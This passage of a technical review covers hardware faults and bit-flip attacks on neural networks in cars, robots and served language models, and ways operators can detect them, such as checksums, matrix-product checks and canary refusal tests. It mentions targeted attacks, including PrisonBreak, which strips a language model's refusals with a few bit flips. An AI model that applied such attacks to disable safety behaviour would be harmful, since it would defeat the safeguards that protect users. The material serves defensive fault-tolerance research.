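Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped bits in the neural network weights of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tested it in the CARLA driving simulator. Each one-minute run began with the car travelling at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits, either at a random moment or when the car was already too close to another vehicle or the edge of its lane. The table shows the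 percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Flipped bits | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random weights | Random | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random weights | Risky | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen bits | Random | 31 | 68 | 21.5 | 59 |
| Chosen bits | Risky | 42.25 | 76 | 24.5 | 61 |

Timing mattered much less here than in the Bayesian search. A wrong weight is still there at the next risky moment, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for one. The "random" moments were also fairly risky, because they fell in a 20-second period when the car was moving fast and closing the gap.

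The rows for random weights look more reassuring than they should, because in those runs Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits, while many of the chosen flips were in exponent bits. The network used 32-bit floating-point weights, so two flips at random bit positions would hit a top exponent bit about 6% of the time. If most of those hits were dangerous, the hazard rate for random flips could be several per cent, and this experiment would not have revealed it. However, working error-correcting memory would normally detect a double flip.

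A newer version of OpenPilot with 16-bit weights was also vulnerable. In two of the traffic situations, chosen bit flips led to an unsafe following distance in 35% of runs and a lane departure in 50%.

### Which part of the software fails first?

Brief faults seem to do more harm in software stages closer to the steering and brakes. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested driving software on simulated roads, running it on a real NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for vehicles and robots. Bit flips in registers reduced the share of completed drives least when they hit perception, more when they hit planning, and most when they hit control. An earlier paper on vehicles and drones, *VAP* (2024), describes the same pattern. A perception error has to pass through planning and control before it reaches the wheels, whereas a control error reaches them directly.

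This doesn't contradict the OpenPilot result, although OpenPilot's network does much of the perception. A flip in a register usually affects one calculation, while the flips in OpenPilot's weights affected every frame.

Later frames also help more in some manoeuvres than in others. On the same Jetson platform, at least 97% of drives succeeded when 1% of camera frames were lost. With 10% lost, the car completed 94% of drives behind another vehicle and 89% of sharp turns, but only 55% of overtaking attempts.

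Recent work on drones deals more with the surrounding system than with the neural network. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) examines voltage faults in flight controllers, both in simulation and on a real microcontroller. It focuses on failsafe functions, such as landing or returning to the launch point, which a drone needs most when something else has already failed. The survey *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) lists radiation-induced errors among the risks to drone missions.

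### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared chosen and random bit flips in models with 8-bit integer weights. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

| Model and setting | No flips | Random flips | Chosen flips |
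|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 88% | 80% (300 flips) | 0% (3 flips) |
| π0, simulated | 70% | About 70% (300 flips) | 0% (about 100 flips) |
| π0.5, simulated | 93% | 97% (300 flips) | 0% (300 flips) |
| π0.5, real arm | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 (100 flips) | 0 of 20 (100 flips) |

For the real arm, the researchers imitated bit flips by changing the weights in software. Twenty attempts are enough to show that the chosen flips ruined the task, but they might not reveal a moderate effect from random flips.

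The OpenVLA result shows that a control loop can also make errors worse. Three flips changed each movement only modestly, but the errors accumulated over about 200 steps until the robot failed. New camera images can't help the robot recover if the model responds wrongly to every image. It took far more flips to make the π0 models fail. These models produce a movement by refining random noise over several steps, but Gao and colleagues could not establish that the refinement was the reason.

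These figures measure task failure rather than danger, so a robot that stands still and one that hits a bystander both score zero. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, observed dangerous movement directly when they caused physical faults in the computer controlling a real arm. A temporary fault spoiled one short batch of movements, and the arm returned to normal within about two seconds, which was long enough for it to lunge at a hand reaching into its workspace. Faults in the loaded weights could make the arm move dangerously until someone shut it down.

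How often a model makes new decisions may matter as much as its type. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) simulated the calculation errors that low voltage causes in an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model plans the task, for example making a stone pickaxe, and a smaller network chooses each action. The agent's success rate collapsed when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong in the planner's calculations, but the smaller network kept working until about 1 in 10,000 were wrong. One bad plan can misdirect hundreds of actions, whereas the smaller network makes a new choice at every step.

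Part of that 5,000-fold gap arises because the planner does about 52 times as much arithmetic each time it runs, so the same error rate gives it many more errors. Its activations also include a few very large values, which make language models more sensitive to faults. As with cars, the harm also depended on when the errors occurred. They did little harm while the agent was looking for trees and much more while it was chopping one down.

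### What safety standards ask

Functional-safety standards accept that hardware can fail. Kučerák and colleagues summarise the requirements of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. Manufacturers must describe how a component can fail, estimate the rate of the faults that remain, and detect or limit any failures that exceed what the intended level of safety allows. ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds guidance for AI components.

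For a neural network, such an estimate comes down to

hazards per hour = faults per hour × share that escape detection × share of those that cause a hazard

Fault and detection rates are hard to obtain because, as Kučerák and colleagues note, makers of commercial AI accelerators generally don't publish how their chips fail. Autonomous vehicles often detect faults by doing a calculation twice and comparing the results. This catches many arithmetic errors, but if both calculations read the same wrong weight, they will produce the same wrong answer and the comparison will miss the fault.

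For learned components, the hardest quantity to estimate is the share of faults that cause a hazard. An engineer can trace a variable in a conventional braking program to the command it affects, but a single weight in a network has no readable purpose. The share also depends on the particular network. The USB accelerator that Kučerák and colleagues tested with electromagnetic pulses failed at different rates with three image classifiers, so test results for a chip don't carry over to every network it runs. Retraining a network could change the result again. Manufacturers therefore have to estimate the share by injecting faults, which brings back the problem of sampling rare events.

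### Measuring harm without a judge

A driving simulator records every vehicle's position, so a program can count hazards without interpretation. Researchers still have to choose the limits that define a hazard, and hazard rates from studies with different limits aren't comparable. Distance measurements also show damage too small to count as a hazard. Apollo's drift from 0.34 to 0.7 metres broke no limit but used up most of the car's margin.

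A test of refusals normally records only whether a person or another model judged that the model refused or complied. The nearest equivalent to distance in the driving tests is how consistently a model refuses the same request over many attempts. The safety failures in Yamamoto and Matsuura's test came from requests on which the model was already unreliable, much as the driving hazards came from frames with little room to spare. Testing random faults on borderline requests could therefore make rare safety failures easier to measure, if researchers also knew how common such requests are in ordinary use.

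Language models also have fewer chances to correct an error than networks that control machines. Software agents sometimes recover from a malformed command, but a chatbot that has given someone dangerous instructions can't take them back in a later reply.

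## Could an operator notice the damage?

An operator can detect most lasting damage to a model's stored numbers fairly easily by checking the numbers themselves. Detecting it from the model's responses is much harder. Defective arithmetic circuits, which caused most of the silent errors that ByteDance found, require separate checks, and an intermittent fault can escape almost any test.

### Memory error counters

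A GPU with error-correcting memory (ECC) counts the errors it corrects and those it can detect but not correct. Once ECC is on, reading these counters adds almost no overhead, though ECC itself uses some memory and slows the GPU somewhat. The counters cover single and double bit flips in the protected memory. A rising number of corrections can also give early warning, because it probably means the chip is failing or under attack.

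In the GPUThor attack on an A6000 workstation card, ECC reported about 99% of the errors it could not correct. It could report a smaller share if a natural defect corrupted many bits at once.

The counters reveal nothing about arithmetic, so a clean memory log is weak evidence that a GPU is healthy.

### Checksums on the weights

A checksum is a short number computed from a larger block of data, and almost any change to the data changes it. Weights stay fixed while a model is in use, so an operator can compute their checksum when loading the model and recompute it from time to time. A good checksum catches any flip of a single bit and practically every larger change, including one made by an intruder, which ECC would accept as valid. It misses any fault that leaves the weights unchanged, such as a defective multiplier or the altered instruction in the GPUBreach attack.

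Each check has to read every weight, which means reading 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion 16-bit weights. Most models already read all their weights for every token they generate, so an hourly check on the GPU would hardly slow the service, but a check before every response could slow it noticeably.

In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier software checks, developed mainly for image classifiers, take too much time and memory in a language model. They use the model's output as a kind of checksum. While the model is known to be undamaged, the operator runs a fixed text through it and stores the numbers from its last layer, just before it picks a token. Later the operator runs the same text and checks that the numbers match exactly. A wrong weight usually changes some activations, and the later layers carry the error through to the output.

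The researchers injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. The table shows the percentage of flips detected in five of the models, by the length of the test text. The last column gives the extra running time when a 200-token test follows every response.

| Model and format | 1 token | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Extra time at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
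| Phi 4 mini, INT8 | 34.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP8 | 8.1 | 68.4 | 97.1 | 99.2 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6 | 84.4 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9 | 69.1 | 93.6 | 98.1 | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 97.7 | 1.0% |

At 200 tokens, detection ranged from 91.1% to 99.8% across the ten models. The abstract's figure of "more than 94%" is true of the average but not of five of the models. Longer texts work better, probably because the model multiplies a damaged weight by a different activation for each token, so the error is more likely to survive rounding at least once. The test also detected every version of two targeted attacks, including PrisonBreak, which removes refusals with 5 to 25 bit flips.

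Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight. Tahmasivand and colleagues call them "silent safe bit-flips" because they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. This is good evidence that the flips do little general damage, but perplexity does not measure refusals. A tiny error can still change a response if the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied.

The method also doesn't examine the KV cache of a user's conversation, and it misses a brief arithmetic error that ends before the test begins. In a mixture-of-experts model, the test text has to pass through every expert, because a damaged expert that it skips can't affect the result. An exact comparison requires the healthy model to give identical numbers each time, so the operator can't change the software, the type of GPU or the way the server groups requests between tests.

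### Checksums on cached blocks

Unlike the weights, the KV cache changes constantly, but a full block should not change again. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, added about 100 lines of code to the serving program vLLM to check this. The modified vLLM computes a checksum when a block is full and recomputes it each time a new request reuses the block. If the two checksums differ, vLLM discards the block and calculates it again from the prompt.

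The check caught all 120 injected flips, 30 at each of four bit positions, and raised no false alarm in 3,000 requests without a fault. A checksum of this kind always detects a single flip, so the trial mainly shows that the code works. A flip that occurs after the check but before the GPU reads the block can still affect at most one group of requests, because the next check finds it. The check cannot detect errors already in a new block when the program computes its checksum, whether they came from a flip or from faulty arithmetic, because the checksum then matches the wrong values.

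The server ran at 13.80 tokens per second with the checksum check and 13.69 without it, a difference within the noise. However, it handled one request at a time, on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary graphics card, every check would have to copy a block of about 2.25 megabytes to the main processor. A system prompt of 10,000 tokens fills 625 blocks, so each request would copy about 1.4 gigabytes. Computing the checksum on the GPU would avoid this copying.

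In April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura offered the change to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they considered such an attack implausible in current deployments.

### Checking a matrix product

Arithmetic needs a different kind of check, because the correct result isn't known in advance. A method from 1984, algorithm-based fault tolerance, uses the fact that the row and column sums of a matrix product can be worked out without the product itself. Take this example:

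```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    A × B = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |            | 43  50 |
```

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by B gives (62, 72), which should match the column sums of the product. It does, because 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those sums gives 41 and 93, which match the product's row sums.

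If a fault flips one bit and turns 43 into 59, the left column adds up to 78 instead of 62, and the bottom row to 109 instead of 93. The wrong number is where that row and column cross, and subtracting the extra 16 repairs it.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, both checks add only about 0.1% to the arithmetic, though moving the data can add more. They miss errors that cancel out in every row and column. Floating-point rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the software has to allow a tolerance, and errors smaller than that can go undetected. The checks also miss a wrong input. If B's 7 had become a 3 in memory, the sums would match the wrong product, unless the software had stored the row sums of the undamaged weights beforehand.

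Recalculating after every detected error can take far more computation than the check itself. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a circuit that recalculates only when errors are likely to matter. It measures how far the column sums are off, ignores errors below a certain size, and counts the rest. If the count passes a limit, the chip repeats the multiplication. The limits differ between parts of the model, because some parts tolerate a few large errors while others fail after very few. The fragile parts feed directly into a rescaling step, where one huge value shrinks all the others.

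Xie and colleagues simulated the circuit in a chip running below its normal voltage to save energy. In one part of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the resulting errors raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. In one part of Llama-3-8B, protection cut the loss of accuracy from 7.64 to 0.47 percentage points. The design added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use. These results measure the remaining damage but don't give a detection rate, since the circuit ignores some errors on purpose.

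Xie and colleagues set the limits for ignoring errors so that perplexity could rise by 0.3 and accuracy could fall by 0.5%. A chip that met those limits might still change some of a model's borderline refusals. The method also relies on ECC for memory faults, and it doesn't cover the specialised circuits that often do the arithmetic when a model writes text for a single user.

Another option is to do the calculation twice and compare the results. *TrainSDC* recommends this during training for attention's queries and keys, because faults there cause lasting harm but barely change the size of later activations. Repeating only those calculations, together with the paper's other protections, added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. A permanent defect can give the same wrong answer twice, so the repeat should run on different hardware if possible.

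### Voltage and other signals from the chip

A chip's supply voltage dips slightly as its circuits switch, so a network that repeats the same job produces a recognisable voltage pattern. Meyers, in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, reports that voltage sensors on a reconfigurable chip can reveal memory faults and stuck bits in under a second, with negligible extra hardware. The paper's summary gives no detection rate. Detecting faults this way would be harder on a server GPU, because its workload changes from moment to moment and one flipped mantissa bit hardly changes how much the circuits switch. ByteDance's defective GPUs showed no unusual temperatures or clock speeds.

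A small circuit can also monitor what the network computes. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor that checks eight numbers for each picture an image classifier processes, such as the largest activation in one layer and the classifier's confidence in its answer. The monitor raises a flag if any of these numbers leaves its normal range. It used about 7% of the logic on a small reconfigurable chip.

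The monitor was tested on 18 damaged versions of a network with 32-bit weights. It flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of pictures for the eight versions that kept their accuracy, about the same as for the undamaged network, and 66.5% to 100% for the ten harmful versions. All ten had lost at least 49 percentage points of accuracy, so the test shows that the monitor detects a large loss of accuracy, but not whether it would detect subtle damage. The 18 versions came from only three random sequences of accumulating bit flips.

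To reduce false alarms, Sateesan and Dushku raise an alarm only when two of the last three pictures have triggered flags. A healthy network has about a 1 in 3,100 chance of doing this at each step, which would still mean a false alarm about every two minutes at 30 pictures a second. They calculate that requiring four flags in six pictures cuts the chance to 1 in 9.2 million. This rule would still catch the hardest of the ten harmful cases within twelve pictures about 94% of the time.

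### Why responses are a poor alarm

Gibberish from a language model is easy to detect automatically, because it is repetitive and has very high perplexity. But most flips don't produce gibberish. In their study of cached blocks, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped 2,400 bits, spread evenly over the 16 bit positions. Of these, 2,075 changed at least one response, but only 176 made the responses collapse into gibberish. A gibberish filter would have caught about 8% of the flips that had any effect. A typical change looked harmless, such as "Oxygen" in place of "Helium" in a list of examples.

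Checking the format of responses helps only a little. In the later study that measured harm, Yamamoto and Matsuura found that 303 of the 659 harmed answers to multiple-choice questions lacked a required closing tag. On the other tasks, every harmed response had the right format. The replies that broke the rule against medical advice all opened with the required refusal, so software that looks for refusal phrases would have passed them. Most of the harm also occurred on requests that the model sometimes got wrong anyway, so a harmed response looks like an ordinary mistake.

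An operator could also save the model's responses to some fixed requests and check later whether they change. But a server processes requests in batches, and a different batch changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which affects the rounding and can change the response. With no fault present, a change in batching altered 17% of replies to medical questions, the same share as a bit flip, and 11% of programs, compared with 13% for a bit flip. An alarm that reacted to every changed response would go off almost as often on an undamaged server as on a damaged one.

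Counting wrong answers better separates a flip from a change in batching. On the multiple-choice questions, the change in batching made 1.5% of answers wrong, and a flip made 3.8% wrong. An operator can measure that difference only on requests with known correct answers, which users' requests rarely have. A flip in a cached block also affects only the requests that share that block, so its effect on the service's average quality can be tiny.

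### How long did real serving faults go unnoticed?

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2025, describes how the company's Claude models gave worse answers for weeks before engineers found out why. The causes were all in software, but the case shows how hard it can be to notice damage that affects only some servers and some requests.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The system usually kept a user on the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

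Two more bugs began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes excluded the most likely next token, but only with certain batch sizes and settings, and it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running. Engineers deployed a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug appeared, and finished rolling it out across Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September.

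Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations and releasing changes to small groups of servers first. According to Anthropic, the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Afterwards the company developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems serving real users. A test on a separate, healthy server would not have revealed the routing error, nor would it reveal a defective GPU elsewhere in the fleet.

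### Does a served model match its reference?

Several statistical tests compare a company's deployed model with a trusted copy. They are usually meant to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but detecting a damaged model is much the same problem.

Model equality testing collects responses to the same prompts from the served model and the trusted copy. It then compares how similar responses are within each group and between the groups:

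difference = similarity within group 1 + similarity within group 2 − 2 × similarity between groups

If both groups come from the same model, the result should be near zero. To see how large it could be by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the responses between the groups and recalculates it. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the test needs only the text of the responses.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one response per prompt from the served model and typically 100 from a trusted copy. It scores all of them with the trusted copy and records where the served response ranks. If the models match, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks suggest a difference. *API-TAIL* (2026) counts the served responses to which the claimed model assigns unusually low probability, so it doesn't need to generate comparison responses. *You've Changed*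 (2025) compares text collected from the same service at different times, so the user doesn't need a trusted copy.

These tests can miss even fairly large changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) measured how often model equality testing detected that a smaller model's weights had been rounded to fewer bits. The detection rate was nearly always below 20% and often about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. The test also found large differences between copies of the same model on different serving software, so an alarm may have a cause other than damage.

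Unlike an outside auditor, an operator can see the model's internal numbers and fix the random seed that determines how it picks tokens. Repeating a request with the same seed on a second device then removes most of the random variation and leaves mainly rounding differences. But a general comparison of text will still be poor at detecting a fault that changes one refusal in a hundred, because 99% of the text is unaffected.

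### How many prompts does a canary test need?

A canary test measures safety behaviour directly. The operator regularly sends the model a fixed set of prompts with known good responses, including harmful requests that it should refuse, and compares the refusal rate with that of a healthy copy. If the healthy rate is *p*₁ and the damaged rate *p*₂, each of the two needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

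prompts. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall in refusals from 99% to 97%,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 770

At 1,000 responses an hour, a device could complete such a test in about 46 minutes. Running it weekly would take about 0.5% of the device's time.

Detecting the fault takes far more prompts if the operator monitors only the average refusal rate of the whole fleet. If one device in 100 has this fault, the average falls from 99% to 98.98%. This drop is 100 times smaller than the drop on the faulty device alone, and the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop.

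| What the operator compares with a healthy copy | Refusal rate | Prompts needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty device | 99% → 97% | 770 |
| One device whose fault is active 10% of the time | 99% → 98.8% | 43,000 |
| Average of a fleet with one faulty device in 100 | 99% → 98.98% | 3.9 million |
| Average of a fleet with one faulty device in 1,000 | 99% → 98.998% | 390 million |

Canary tests therefore have to run separately on each device, or on each group of GPUs that holds one copy of the model. With 100 devices, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about five healthy ones in every round. The operator could retest those, or use a stricter threshold from the start. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% per device would raise the number of prompts needed to about 1,800 per device, or 180,000 in total. Detecting the damage from the fleet average would take more than 20 times as many.

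The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Suppose the model always refuses 90% of the harmful prompts, with or without the fault, and the other 10% are borderline. If the fault lowers refusals on the borderline prompts from 90% to 70%, the overall rate falls from 99% to 97%, as in the example above. A canary set containing only borderline prompts would need about 60 prompts on each side of the comparison instead of 770.

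An operator can find prompts that the healthy model sometimes gets wrong by sampling its response to each prompt many times, without injecting faults. Yamamoto and Matsuura used 16 samples per prompt, which would miss about 44% of the prompts that the model handles correctly 95% of the time. The test set should also be varied. All the medical-advice failures in their study occurred on two of 89 questions, so a small set might contain no prompt that a given fault affects, and repeating the set would not reveal that fault.

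Even a good canary test is much less efficient than checking the model's numerical values. *LM-Fix* runs one fixed text on each device and detects over 90% of single-bit flips in the weights. Canary prompts are more useful for checking whether a fault has changed the model's refusals, and for catching faults and software bugs that the other checks don't cover.

### Faults that come and go

An intermittent fault is harder to detect because unaffected responses shrink the measured change, just as healthy devices do in a fleet average. If the fault affects 10% of a device's responses, the refusal rate falls by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, and the test needs 43,000 prompts. Collecting them at 770 a week would take more than a year. If the fault affects 1% of responses, the test needs 3.9 million prompts, the same as for one faulty device in 100.

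These figures assume that the fault affects canary prompts as often as users' requests. A fault that appears only when the chip is hot, or only for certain numbers, may never occur during a test on an idle device. Short tests spread through the day and mixed with normal traffic are more likely to catch it. Keeping each device's results from week to week also helps, because weak evidence from individual tests can add up.

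Recording which hardware produced each response also helps. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback tool that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. Separate tests of each type of hardware found slight performance problems on some older machines, and OpenAI removed those machines. The investigation found no single large cause, and Tibo doesn't say whether the older machines had physical faults.

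A later OpenAI case did involve faulty hardware, though in a search system that supplies data to ChatGPT and not in a model. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes program crashes that seemed impossible. Engineers at first ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then sorted a year of crash records automatically and found two unrelated problems. An old software bug had caused crashes in many places. The other crashes all came from one region and had a clear start date, and engineers traced them to a single computer whose processor sometimes calculated incorrectly.

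Several weeks of stress tests on that computer failed to reproduce the error, but the crashes stopped when OpenAI took the computer out of service. The engineers had a record of each crash the faulty processor caused, an advantage that the operator of a language model may not have.

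## What would an open testbed have to show?

An open testbed would have to show whether faults in real chips change a model's safety behaviour the way simulated faults do, and let other researchers repeat the measurement. Most of the parts are already public, including software that injects faults, boards that test memory, equipment that disturbs chips, and programs that run safety tests. Nobody appears to have combined them, and the weakest part is the link between simulated and physical faults.

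### What the open tools can reach

PyTorchFI, LLMFI and LLTFI inject faults in software while a model runs, and NVBitFI changes the results of individual GPU instructions. DRAM Bender tests bare memory chips. ChipWhisperer disturbs a working chip with voltage dips, ChipSHOUTER does so with electromagnetic pulses, and the OpenTitan project has built a test framework around both. Inspect AI, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs and scores evaluations of language models. The software for all of these is public, although ChipSHOUTER itself is a commercial product.

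| Tool | Faults it causes | Hardware covered | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorchFI | Changed weights or activations | Anything that runs PyTorch | Reach GPU instructions or circuits |
| LLMFI | Bit flips in weights or activations, at a chosen layer and stage of the response | Anything that runs PyTorch | Imitate crashes or wrong memory addresses |
| LLTFI | Errors in a compiler's intermediate code | Ordinary processors | Reproduce how a GPU runs the model |
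| NVBitFI | Bit flips, zeros or random values in instruction results | NVIDIA GPUs | Reach schedulers and memory buffers |
| DRAM Bender | Physical flips from heat, slow refresh or repeated access | DDR4 and HBM2 chips on test boards | Run a model or test GDDR |
| ChipWhisperer, ChipSHOUTER | Physical faults from voltage dips or pulses | Chips within the researcher's reach | Show which stored value changed |
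| OpenTitan framework | The same physical faults, in automated tests | OpenTitan security chips | Test AI workloads |
| Inspect AI | None | Any model that can receive its prompts | Cause or detect a fault |

Huang, Di and Li built LLMFI for *Not All Errors Are Equal*. A researcher writes a configuration file that specifies the type of fault, the layer, and the moment in the response. LLMFI then uses hooks, small functions that PyTorch calls just before or after a layer runs, to inject memory faults before the layer and computation faults after it. The model runs about 10% to 15% slower than usual, so large samples are practical.

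Hooks act only at a layer's inputs and outputs. Chai and colleagues object that tools that rely on them miss much of how a GPU runs a language model, for example when the software merges several operations into one. They instead used *NVBitFI*, which needs no source code and so can also inject faults into NVIDIA's ready-made libraries. The original tool injects one fault per run at a random place, but Chai and colleagues extended it to inject several and to let the user choose the instruction type and the bit.

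Simulating the chip itself would allow faults to be studied in any part of it, but this is extremely slow, and GPU makers keep their recent designs secret. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a study by NVIDIA engineers who had the design of their own GPU, still needed over three million simulator-hours for 63 very small programs.

DRAM Bender replaces a computer's memory controller, so researchers can send a memory chip any command at any moment, change how often it refreshes, and read the raw bit flips. *A Modern Large-Scale Memory Characterization Laboratory* (Olgun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 100 of these set-ups at ETH Zürich and lists support for DDR4 and HBM2. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) later added another HBM2 board to the public version.

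Open test equipment does not cover GDDR, although a low-cost testbed would probably use GDDR cards. When Lin and colleagues published GPUHammer in 2025, they knew of no earlier Rowhammer study of GDDR6, HBM2e or HBM3, and attributed the gap to the lack of open test equipment. Researchers can still test GDDR on a working graphics card, but the GPU controls memory refresh, and ECC may hide some bit flips.

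Open equipment for physical faults mostly comes from the security industry. lowRISC, the non-profit company that runs OpenTitan, describes over 230 tests for the project's security chips. Its framework sets up the equipment, puts the chip in a known state, and stores the results in a database. The chip also switches on a pin as the sensitive operation begins, to trigger the equipment. Kučerák and colleagues had no such signal when they pulsed a USB accelerator. Their timing varied by milliseconds, so they could not tell which layer of the network they had hit.

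Nobody seems to have adapted the OpenTitan framework to neural networks. *From Glitches to Leaks*, a 2026 ICMC talk, described using existing equipment to make a commercial AI chip report nonexistent objects and miss real ones while it otherwise ran normally. The speakers called for a structured framework for AI workloads.

### Do simulated faults behave like real ones?

Software injection assumes a particular form of fault, usually one or two flipped bits in one number. If real faults look different, even a large, careful study can give the wrong answer.

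Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, checked this assumption for networks that detect objects in pictures. They put two older NVIDIA GPUs, the K40 and the V100, in neutron beams hundreds of millions of times as intense as natural radiation at ground level, and recorded how often a silent error changed what a network detected. Then they used a modified NVBitFI to inject four kinds of fault into the same type of network: a single flipped bit, a single random value, random values across a warp, and zeros across a warp. A warp is a group of 32 threads that a GPU runs together.

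A mix of all four caused wrong detections at a rate close to the beam's. Single bit flips gave a rate 3.5 times lower than the mix in FP16 and 8.7 times lower in FP32. One particle often corrupts many results at once, for instance by upsetting the circuit that schedules a warp, and a single flip can't reproduce that.

The gap between the results for single flips and for the mix of faults is more convincing than the match with the beam results. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults only on images where the beam had already caused a wrong detection, which probably raised all the simulated rates. They also used each kind of fault equally often, though the beam results didn't show that real faults occur in equal shares.

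ECC also changes the mix of faults. On YOLOv1, an older object detector, 8% of silent errors changed the detections with ECC off, and 61% did with it on. ECC corrects many of the small errors in memory, so a larger share of the remaining errors come from unprotected circuits and affect many numbers. A single flipped weight is therefore a better model of a fault on a card without ECC than of one on a data-centre GPU.

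Proton tests give similar results. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a test of a Google TPU in a 67 MeV proton beam. Errors in the TPU's high-bandwidth memory appeared as uncorrectable ECC errors, which stopped the test. The silent errors came mainly from the processor's logic and on-chip memory.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes a more realistic way to inject faults through software, without a beam. The software divides a layer's results into blocks that match the GPU's warps. It then randomly sets each corrupted value to zero, infinity or "not a number", or flips several of its bits, using the frequencies from NVIDIA's simulation of permanent defects in logic circuits. Someone would still have to compare those frequencies with a physically defective GPU.

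A testbed should compare heat with software fault injection on both the bit flips they produce and the model's resulting behaviour. Software injection is good enough for studying refusals if it changes them by the same amount as heat does, even if the flips differ. If the recorded flips match but the behaviour doesn't, the record has probably missed some faults.

### One experiment, step by step

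Rubey and colleagues came closest to such a testbed with their paired runs of software agents, but they simulated all their faults. A small research group could try a physical version, using heat to cause the faults.

1. The researchers choose an open-weight model with about four billion BF16 weights, which take up 8 gigabytes. They load it on five workstation cards of the same type, with GDDR6 memory and ECC switched off. The model handles one request at a time and always picks the highest-scoring token.
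2. Before collecting data, they publish their hypotheses, the smallest effect they care about, the sample size, and the rules for excluding a run.
3. They heat the memory in some sessions and not in others, in random order. *ScaleDisturb* (2026) describes heater pads and a controller that hold memory chips within half a degree of a target temperature, though on DRAM Bender boards and not on graphics cards.
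4. After each session, they copy the weights back from the GPU and compare them with the original file, bit by bit. They log every flip, along with the temperature, clock speed and any crashes. Between prompts, the card also repeats some multiplications with known answers to catch arithmetic errors.
5. They copy each recorded memory fault into the model on an unheated card, one fault at a time, and run the full set of prompts. The undamaged model answers the same prompts, so every response from a damaged copy has a clean partner.
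6. They do the same with two comparison groups. One has random flips chosen by software, and the other has tiny changes to the weights, similar to rounding errors.
7. Inspect AI sends the prompts and stores the responses. The prompts include harmful requests and ability questions on which the undamaged model is about equally reliable. Raters label the responses without knowing which copy wrote them, and the researchers report how many incoherent pairs they leave out.
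8. They release the code, the fault logs and the raw responses, including the ones they left out.

A preliminary trial has to find a temperature at which bits flip but the card keeps working. Its data should stay out of the results, because searching for faults makes them look more common than they are. Kučerák and colleagues separated their search from their measurements for this reason. They also remeasured the undamaged networks each day and repeated one test on a second day. The number of trials in each of the four outcome classes differed by at most one between the two days.

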